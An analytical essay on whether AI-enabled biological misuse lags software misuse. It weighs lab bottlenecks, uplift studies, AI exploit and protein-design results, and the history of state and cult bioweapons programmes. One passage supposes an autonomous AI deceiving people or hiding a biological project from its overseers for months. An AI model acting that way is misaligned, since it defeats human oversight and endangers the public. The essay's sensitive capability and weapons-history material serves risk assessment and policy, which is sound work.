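# Is biology a slower route to AI misuse than software? Laboratories, regulation and the incentives of AI companies

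## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Governments and AI companies focus particularly on two forms. In the software form, a person uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and write programs that exploit them. In the biological form, a person uses AI to help make or spread something that causes disease or poisoning. Some people argue that the biological form is less pressing because biology needs laboratories, equipment, trained staff and permissions, while a cyberattack needs little more than a computer. Some also claim that AI companies make their money from software and have little reason to pay for the laboratory work that would close the gap.

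This debate involves two kinds of AI system. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns mainly from text. Companies now use these models to build agents, which plan, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A biological design tool learns from biological data, and scientists use it for tasks such as proposing new proteins. Both kinds of system work in silico, meaning on a computer, while physical experiments on cells, molecules or organisms take place in a wet lab.

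Researchers describe AI's contribution as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Uplift on computer-based tasks need not carry over to laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks when they had LLMs. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference in how many novices finished the work with and without LLMs. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching and that written instructions do not fully convey.

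### The argument in premises

Its defenders rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from their various versions, it runs as follows.

1. A biological threat harms nobody until someone makes it physically and releases it.
2. The physical work needs a laboratory, equipment, materials, protocols that function on site, skilled people and permissions, and it takes time.
3. AI supplies mainly information and reasoning, which are only part of what the work needs.
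4. In software, by contrast, a model's output is code, and code can act at once. AI therefore removes more of the difficulty from a cyberattack than from a biological attack.
5. To remove the remaining difficulty in biology, AI systems would need laboratory capacity: robots, facilities and large amounts of experimental data.
6. Commercial developers earn more from software than they would from laboratories, so they will not build that capacity.
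7. The gap between software and biology will therefore last.

The first four premises form the physical half of the argument and the last three form the commercial half. The physical half describes how things stand at a given moment. It supports a forecast only when combined with the commercial half, or some substitute for it, because an obstacle that exists today may not last if somebody is working to remove it. The commercial half also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody other than an AI company would build the missing capacity.

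Hardly anyone disputes that causing harm requires physical work. The serious disagreement is about how much of the difficulty lies in finding information. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, AI matters a good deal if finding information is the hard part, but adds less, at least for now, if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel and years of practice.

### Who holds it

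The blogger eurydicelives gives the most direct recent statement of the physical half of the argument in the 2026 essay *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*. eurydicelives, who disclaims any expertise in AI risk generally, objects that AI commentators talk about a laboratory as if it were a factory that turns a recipe into a product. According to the essay, suppliers want to know who their customers are, materials are expensive, living systems behave erratically, and several steps in an ordinary project fail more than one time in ten. Each failure wastes time and money, and each reorder gives someone another chance to notice. eurydicelives concedes that AI can explain procedures and help with troubleshooting, but argues that the thinking was never the main constraint. The blogger also doubts that even ten more years of AI development would make biological weapons as sensible a choice for an AI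 system as digital ones. That is a long forecast to base on an account of present-day laboratory work, and the essay offers no measurements to support it.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published research and reaches a more guarded position. It organises the research around a "biorisk chain", which runs from a person's intention, through an idea and biological data, to a physical agent, its testing and its release. Access to information belongs to the early part of the chain. The later stages require specialist training and well-equipped laboratories, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials. Peppin and colleagues argue that policy should focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools already allow. The studies available in 2024 found no statistically significant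 increase in risk from LLMs compared with the internet alone. Training data for biological design tools are expensive to produce and often proprietary, so Peppin and colleagues expected slower and less predictable progress there than in other branches of AI. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their evidence concerns models that are now several generations old, so the finding about LLMs is dated, though the chain is still usable as a framework.

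A third version comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis assessed the tools of autumn 2023 and agreed that producing a biological agent takes hands-on experience as well as information. But her main conclusion, that people can already cause biological harm without AI, even if they aren't experts, is in tension with the essay. Both writers expect AI to add fairly little, eurydicelives because the physical work is so difficult, and Batalis largely because the necessary knowledge was available before chatbots existed. Batalis's reasoning supports the view that AI's contribution is modest, but it gives no reason to think biology is safe.

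The scholarly case for the physical half is stronger on skill than any of these. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a user without prior training cannot tell good AI guidance from bad, and that even faultless instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Teams and organisations also hold some tacit knowledge collectively, so no single person, however well advised, has everything a weapons programme requires.

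The commercial half of the argument has much less published support. eurydicelives does not discuss company finances, and neither the CSET explainer nor the review of the literature makes the claim. *Why is AI for Biology so difficult?* (2025), a researcher's reflections on a machine-learning conference, comes closest. It remarks that biology has become so expensive that research has to be profitable unless wealthy patrons fund it, and that confirming a computer prediction in a wet lab can take years. By contrast, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes biology as an emerging core commercial frontier for AI companies.

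### Who disputes it

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, is one of the argument's critics, but it accepts that software came first and that biological harm needs materials, equipment and physical work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* takes its title from Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed governments in 2026. The paper predicts a similar moment in biology, arguing that models are improving at several parts of the biological workflow together. These include laboratory troubleshooting, which used to depend on judgement that scientists developed over years of training. If expert judgement becomes cheap and available on demand, then "mainly information" understates what AI provides.

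SecureBio relies here on an index that combines scores from several benchmarks, and those scores rise clearly from one generation of models to the next. The scores measure what a model can answer or write, but they don't establish whether a person with the answer can then do the work.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, also accepts that laboratories, trained personnel and specialised equipment remain barriers. It argues that these barriers are weakening because LLMs can supply some knowledge that people used to gain only by working in laboratories, and because insiders and models outside company safeguards reduce the protection the barriers give. It does not claim that AI fully replaces hands-on expertise. Its position is closer to that of Peppin and colleagues than the tone of either suggests. Both accept that the barriers exist,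 but they disagree about how long the barriers will last and how much policy should rely on them.

### Slower, less likely, less harmful

People who find the argument persuasive tend to conclude that biology is a slower route to misuse than software, that biological misuse is less likely, or that its expected harm is smaller. They often don't notice which of these conclusions they have drawn, though each needs more support than the one before.

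The physical half of the argument implies fairly directly that biology is slower, and the record of 2026 fits this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* classed the company's new models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology. For a later model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the next level up, in cybersecurity. Software therefore seems to have moved first, but OpenAI already applies its "High" safeguards to biology, so it does not regard the lag as long.

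The likelihood of misuse depends on how many people try and on each person's chance of success. eurydicelives argues that this chance is low because a project has many uncertain steps, and multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. If a project has twenty steps and each works 90% of the time, all twenty work at the first attempt about 12% of the time. The arithmetic is sound, but it also means that help that raised every step to 95% would roughly triple the result, to 36%. The number of people who try has little to do with laboratories. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, observes that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Batalis told the same outlet that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge or something else has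 held people back. Her CSET explainer adds that the belief alone that chatbots make the work easier could draw in people who would otherwise never have considered it.

Uplift and likelihood are therefore different quantities, and forecasters treat them as such. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from LLMs.

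Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, and the argument's premises include nothing about severity. If a biological attack were a hundredth as likely as a serious cyberattack but a thousand times as destructive, its expected harm would still be ten times greater. Those figures are invented, but they show that anyone defending the strongest conclusion has to estimate severity as well as likelihood. SecureBio's case rests largely on severity, because pathogens copy themselves and attackers in biology have the advantage over defenders. eurydicelives infers a very small risk from a low probability without estimating the damage a successful attack would do.

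### Four kinds of actor

The premises also change their truth value with the person, or thing, that is supposed to do the harm.

The physical half of the argument is most convincing for a novice. Someone with no laboratory, training or institutional standing lacks nearly everything the work requires, and information is a small part of it. But AI companies set their safety thresholds for a more capable person than the one the laboratory trials recruited. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 rules, quotes a definition of "novice" that covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise refers to people with basic technical backgrounds and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. A reassuring result for complete beginners does not automatically extend to people with that background.

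A trained scientist already has the skill and often the laboratory. eurydicelives infers that AI matters little for such people, because they could attempt harm without it and would still face obstacles from colleagues and purchasing rules. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* concludes nearly the opposite, that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and arrives earlier. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors. Much of this disagreement goes away once the scientist's goal is specified. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes lowering the barriers to existing capabilities from raising the ceiling of harm. An expert needs little help to repeat what the scientific literature already describes. For something new, expertise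 itself may be scarce, and Anthropic names scarce human expertise as the primary barrier to novel weapons, even for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. If that is right, the claim that AI supplies "only" information is little reassurance about such a team.

States can pay for laboratories, staff them and issue their own permissions, so access is not the obstacle for them. Meeting the physical requirements still takes work, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that governments also struggle with organisation and skill. eurydicelives accepts that a country could misuse its own facilities and thinks the danger is about the same with or without AI. The commercial half of the argument has almost no force here, because a government that wants laboratory capacity doesn't have to wait for an AI company to find it profitable.

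Another possible actor is an AI system acting by itself, though "misuse" fits this case badly because no human misuser need exist. Because the system has no hands, it would have to persuade or deceive people into doing the work, or control a robotic laboratory. In either case, eurydicelives argues, it would have to hide the project from its overseers for months, even though easier digital means were available. One reader replied to the essay that this assumes today's level of supervision, and that few people might notice anything wrong in an economy where AI designs much of the research and robots, or staff who barely understand it, carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern about agents that run biological workflows with limited human involvement. Whether anyone builds such laboratories matters more for this actor than for the other three, so the argument depends most on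 its commercial half in this case.

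## Why does AI advance faster in software than in laboratory biology?

The usual explanation is that software gives faster feedback. People and AI systems make progress by trying something and finding out whether it worked. In software this often takes seconds and costs almost nothing, while in laboratory biology it can take weeks and the results may be hard to interpret. This difference is the main technical support for premise 4, the claim that AI removes more of the difficulty from a cyberattack than from a biological attack.

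### The feedback loop

A model repairing a faulty program can change the code and run automatic tests to see which parts now work. It can then use the error messages to revise the code and test it again, without anyone watching. A failed attempt uses only a little computing time, and a hundred copies of the model can try different repairs at once. Once a repair passes the tests, anyone can copy it almost for free, and it will usually behave the same way on other machines.

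Developers train models with the same loop. In reinforcement learning, they give a model huge numbers of tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that whatever led to success becomes more frequent. A computer can score code automatically, and it can score mathematics when a program can check the proof. These scores are imperfect, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, but developers can generate them by the million. AI companies also sell software work, which gives them a commercial reason to continue this training.

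Biologists in a laboratory have to make something, wait, and then measure it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or even weeks, with no obvious way to hurry it. Experiments on animals can take months, and those on people often take years. Amodei, who used to work in biology, adds that good data are scarcer than data in general, because thousands of other things are going on in a cell besides the one a scientist wants to measure. A faulty program often produces an error message that points to the fault. When a biology experiment fails, the cause may be a wrong idea, poor material or a mistake, and finding out which can take another experiment.

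For some questions, a computer can score biological designs reliably, so developers don't have to wait for laboratory results. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes a joint project with a biotechnology company, says that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Slow laboratory testing therefore holds back the training of models as well as their use. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise says that major AI gains have been slower to arrive in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires laboratory work.

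### Results in software

An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, shows how much a model can do when it can check its own work. Such schemes prove that a message or website is authentic, and HAWK was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. No working system depended on it, but it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size. One researcher, who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, supervised the work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.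 The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less, though larger versions remain impractical to break.

Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dropped the decisive idea as infeasible, but another picked it up and got it to work, so the early mistake did little harm. The model then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack, which let the researcher confirm that it worked without a long argument among experts.

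A second result in the same announcement was much harder to check. Over about a week, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor but still requires far too much computation for anyone to carry out. The researchers couldn't test it by running it, and two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A later attack on another weakened cipher takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, so they could check it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered it. An outside cryptographer, writing in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), judged the HAWK and AES results very different in quality. All three attacks are software, yet checking them took anywhere from hours of computing to weeks of human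 work. The speed of AI progress depends on quick, reliable checks, which some work done entirely on computers lacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

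Epoch AI was much less sure about the gain in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected organisations up to $100 million in usage credits to search their own software. Some of the increase may reflect more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, an already heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than older tools.

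Epoch AI suspects that the practical advance is partly a drop in false alarms. A model that can write an exploit can use it to show that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people the work of investigating. Skill at writing exploits therefore makes feedback on finding flaws easier to get.

The benchmark scores in that review soon became dated. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits, among the newer benchmarks on which models could still improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect ExploitBench score for Astra with production safeguards switched off, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier been unable to rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and now states that it does.

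### Results in biology

AI has had striking results in biology too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models designing proteins through reasoning and code, a job scientists had mostly given to specialised biological design tools. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins intended to attach to five target proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a target. Specialised models supplied the sequences and helped select the candidates, and an outside laboratory made and tested them. According to a Taiwanese news report, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), 35 of the 322 proteins (10.9%) showed signs of binding, with between 1 and 18 successes per target.

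A drug project may need only a few good binders, so 11% is a useful rate. But software had already selected these 322 candidates, and it couldn't identify the 35 that would bind, so the laboratory had to make them all. Binding is also only an early requirement. 羅 reports that nobody has yet established how specific or stable these proteins are, whether they have the intended biological effect, or whether they would be safe and effective as treatments. Answering those questions requires more experiments, some much slower than a binding test.

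Success depends heavily on the task. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing small binding proteins, 75 of 88 designs worked for one target and only 8 of 59 for another. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar project that Anthropic published in August, in which Claude chose and ran openly available design tools. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. A sixteenth target clumped together in the laboratory and gave no usable measurement. The two companies used different targets and methods, so their percentages do not show whose model is better.

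The 60 hours spent on HAWK included the proof that the attack worked. But in the protein projects, a laboratory had to test the models' designs before anyone knew which were any good.

### What faster thinking can save

A formula from computing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl considered what happens when one part of a job gets faster and the rest does not. Let p be the share of the original time that goes into the part that gets faster, and let s be the factor by which that part speeds up. The whole job then speeds up by

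S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical ten-month drug-research project, scientists spend four months thinking (reading, designing and analysing) and six months doing laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 100, so S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7. The thinking now takes 0.04 months, or roughly a day, and the whole project takes 6.04 months, so speeding up the thinking further could save at most another day.

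The same AI would speed up a software project far more. A project with nine and a half months of thinking and half a month of running tests would take about 0.6 months, a speed-up of nearly 17 times. The AI is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of the work it can't accelerate.

This calculation assumes that better thinking leaves the laboratory work unchanged, which is often false. Better designs fail less often, and better analysis can show which experiments are unnecessary. If AI also halves the laboratory work, the drug project takes 3.04 months instead of 6.04, and the speed-up rises from 1.7 to about 3.3.

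A higher success rate saves much time only if it reduces the number of rounds that must be done one after another. A laboratory that tests 300 proteins side by side may need about as long as one that tests 30, so a better success rate can save a lot of money but only a few days. If the six months consist of four rounds of about six weeks, each building on the one before, the scientists have to reach their goal in two rounds to finish in three months. For the whole project to become ten times faster, the laboratory work would have to shrink from six months to less than one month.

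Drug developers describe much the same problem. One participant in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, who works on machine learning for drugs close to clinical testing, says that the field rarely lacks interesting early ideas, but that testing each one is expensive. The last stages are the slowest. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that outcomes such as disability or death take a long time to measure, however good the drug candidate is, and that trials of treatments for ageing could take decades.

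Drug trials are a poor model for misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm has no reason to prove that a product is safe. They are useful here only for illustrating how physical work limits the gain from faster thinking. Amdahl's law also covers only how long a job takes for somebody who can finish it. AI might change the outcome for a person who would have given up without help, even if the laboratory work took as long as ever.

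### Amodei's case for fast progress

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes the same limit in economic terms. Amodei argues that extra intelligence is worth little when something else is scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The essay lists five things that can limit intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He considers the first three the most important for biology research, along with human rules and habits once clinical trials begin.

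Amodei nevertheless expects AI to transform biology. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, invents methods of measurement, and directs people or laboratory robots, whereas he says sceptics imagine only a tool for analysing data that others have produced. He attributes more than half of progress in the field to roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, from the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. If a lack of insight is what limits these discoveries, AI could make them at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

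This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because much of the predicted gain comes from running many projects at once, each of which can stay fairly slow. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since experiments have to follow one another and some will go wrong. Parallel projects also need more space, equipment and staff, so this kind of acceleration helps large laboratories and governments far more than it helps a lone individual.

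The forecast is explicitly guesswork, it concerns AI much stronger than any that existed in 2024, and its author runs a company that sells AI. So far, its account of the limits has held up better than its timetable, although the timetable starts only once such AI exists. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Amodei later admitting that AI companies, including Anthropic, have yet to deliver on their big promises to benefit the world.

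### Where the contrast is overdrawn

People often compare a finished piece of code with an unfinished biological project. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, reports that the AI model Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But an exploit is only part of an attack on a hospital or a bank. The attacker still has to get into the organisation's systems and avoid detection while defenders look for the intrusion and repair the flaw. A criminal group may also need people to deceive staff or move stolen money, and preparations can last for months.

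Tests of whole attacks gave less clear results than tests of single skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed the entire attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. These tests predate Astra, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that software has obstacles beyond writing code, though these usually involve less waiting than a biological experiment.

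Much of biology now happens on computers too, which weakens the contrast with software. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, trained a protein model on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life. Its researchers used the accompanying design system to search for proteins that bind five targets involved in cancer and immunity. The computer search took days, while such work had previously taken months. They still needed experiments to test the results, but discarding poor ideas on a computer leaves scientists with fewer to test in the laboratory.

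Laboratory methods are also improving, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* argues that biologists could learn from how quickly programmers try new tools and adopt or drop them. Its example is a routine laboratory task that simpler methods have reduced from several steps to one over the past 15 years, even though many people had considered it a solved problem. Better methods could therefore shorten the six months in the drug example, and robotic experiments could shorten them further.

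People disagree about how far computers can replace experiments. Amodei has become more optimistic since 2024. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux, a blogger hostile to Anthropic's approach to biosecurity, quotes a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei predicts that AI simulation may soon replace slow and expensive experiments in many steps of the clinical process. Cremieux treats the passage as a sign of ignorance about biology. The protein results don't fully support either view. On one target, 85% of GPT-6.2's redesigned proteins bound, so for that narrow task the computer had already done most of the screening. On another, 14% bound, and the researchers had to test the designs to learn which target was easier.

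## What does the history of biological weapons say about skill and organisation?

The claim that biological misuse needs skilled people as well as a laboratory rests mainly on the record of twentieth-century weapons programmes. Several had money, equipment and the scientific literature, and still achieved less than their sponsors wanted. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) concludes that developing such weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely brings the expected results however much a state or group invests. If that is right, easier access to information removes less of the difficulty than people tend to assume.

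### Knowledge that instructions leave out

Much of this case depends on tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) use the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge into three types. Weak tacit knowledge could in principle be written down, but people haven't done so because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it isn't practical. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, which a learner acquires only by doing. Collective tacit knowledge develops among specialists who work together.

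Even weak tacit knowledge can be slow to pass on, since a mentor can explain a missing detail only after somebody notices the gap. Bodily skill takes practice, and according to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, teacher and pupil may both be unaware of what the pupil is learning, so they have to work side by side for a long time. Collective knowledge largely disappears when a team breaks up. Second Thoughts compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly with an experienced person supervising.

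*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of *Barriers to Bioweapons* with a reply from its author, describes a controversial virology experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but was reported in an article only eight pages long. It also describes how the US government struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a foam for its Trident missile warheads because the specialists who used to make it had retired. Practical skill is also hard to acquire, on a much smaller scale, in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer living cells. Jefferson and colleagues quote a student who had hoped to get some laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then use them.

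### Five programmes

*Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Its author interviewed former participants in the American and Soviet programmes. She attributes the results of all five programmes partly to internal conditions, such as management and the organisation of work, and partly to external ones, such as political support and foreign help.

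The United States worked on biological weapons for almost three decades before it stopped in 1969. It could research, produce and test them, but, as Eden and colleagues recount, it never made one that suited its armed forces. The programme had low priority, no unified management and frequent reorganisations.

The Soviet programme was far larger. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the whole complex at about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a total of about 70,000. Of these, 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. The lower total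 comes from Biopreparat's former deputy chief and the higher one from Kenneth Alibek, its former deputy director for science. These are probably the same man, so the two totals don't confirm each other. The Soviet documents that might settle the matter remain classified. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that what outsiders know comes mostly from civilian staff whose clearances did not cover high-level decisions.

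One Soviet episode is the best single piece of evidence that written instructions are not enough. A Russian institute sent a design to a production plant in Kazakhstan, with samples and extensive protocols, but the plant's staff could not reproduce it, even though they were professionals with state support. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that success took five years. Scientists from the institute had to bring the missing knowledge by working alongside the plant's staff, who then needed long experimentation to adapt the process to local conditions. The result still differed from the original.

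Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the wider Soviet disappointments on political interference, fragmented projects and secrecy, which kept one facility's advances from reaching the others. Staff often falsified results. In her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, she argues that by the 1960s the Soviet Union had achieved about as much as the United States, despite starting 20 years earlier. Two more decades of heavy spending did not produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents. Secrecy did serve its main purpose, though, since outsiders learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

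Iraq chose staff for its biological weapons programme based on loyalty to the ruling party over scientific competence, and managed them through fear. In South Africa, by contrast, political and military leaders left the programme alone, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that the book never properly defines success, since a programme can fall short of its military's hopes and still be able to kill many people. He points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He also notes that South Africa's programme supplied weapons for assassinations, which was what its sponsors mainly wanted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accident is not a weapon, and that she counts a programme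 as a success only if it produced a working weapon that can cause mass casualties. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. Her own cases therefore show that the barriers delay a determined and wealthy state, but not that they stop it.

Hymans also asks how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one accomplished anything, and suggests that its size and fragmentation gave scientists some protection from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few facility directors and politicians who worked around the system. Either way, the Soviet record reflects both the difficulty of biology and the effects of bad government, which are hard to separate. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, similarly concludes that a programme with so many other problems is a poor test of whether genetic engineering is useful for weapons.

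Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but a government can try to acquire it by hiring the people who have it. GAO reported that as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers remained at the former weapons institutes after the Soviet collapse, and that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to acquire their expertise. The United States allocated about $20 million between 1994 and 1999 to joint research projects intended to keep such scientists in peaceful work, and planned to spend about $220 million on a broader effort over the following five years.

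### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo matters most for the present debate because it had no state behind it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how it grew from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s into an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Their training had not given them practical experience of the particular work the cult attempted.

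Aum Shinrikyo's management was erratic. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, restarted the biological programme in 1992 apparently on a whim, and the cult's other interests included earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Fear of discovery also disrupted its weapons work. When police who knew nothing about that work arrested three of the cult's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

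The cult released material several times between 1990 and 1993 without any known human casualties. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) followed up one release in a Tokyo neighbourhood. A 1999 survey of doctors at 39 medical facilities serving the highest-risk area, where about 7,000 people lived, found no cases. Residents had made 118 complaints about the smell on a single day in 1993. Officials visited and collected samples, but they didn't suspect a weapon or test for microbes. eurydicelives counts on outsiders noticing failures, but here dozens of people noticed the smell and the authorities still didn't find out what the cult was doing.

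When obstacles in biology blocked biological attacks, Aum turned to chemical weapons. Its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, according to *Infectious Disease Threats in the Twenty-First Century*.

How much the case proves depends on why the cult failed. The most detailed study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, considers the failure overdetermined, because each obstacle the cult met had several more behind it. But he attributes its struggles as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may be less inept. A reader of Second Thoughts with laboratory experience goes further and calls Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again. One case cannot show whether a better-run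 group with the same money would also have failed.

### The argument from many steps

eurydicelives's argument multiplies the odds of many uncertain steps. For a team with ten independent steps and an 80% chance of completing each, that gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

That figure assumes that a single failure ends the project, but laboratories routinely repeat failed work. If the team can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, both attempts fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each step then works 96% of the time, and the whole project succeeds with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. One retry per step makes success six times as likely, so a long list of steps is weak evidence that a project will fail unless we also know what happens after a failed step.

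Retries help much less when the same cause produces both failures. Suppose that half of the 20% failure rate is bad luck, and the other half comes from something the team doesn't know and cannot work out. Trying again helps only with the bad luck. With one retry per step, the project succeeds about 31% of the time, and even unlimited retries can't raise that above 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Aum's record looks more like missing knowledge than a run of bad luck, since largely the same people kept trying for years and nothing worked. The plant in Kazakhstan got past this kind of failure when outside experts came to help.

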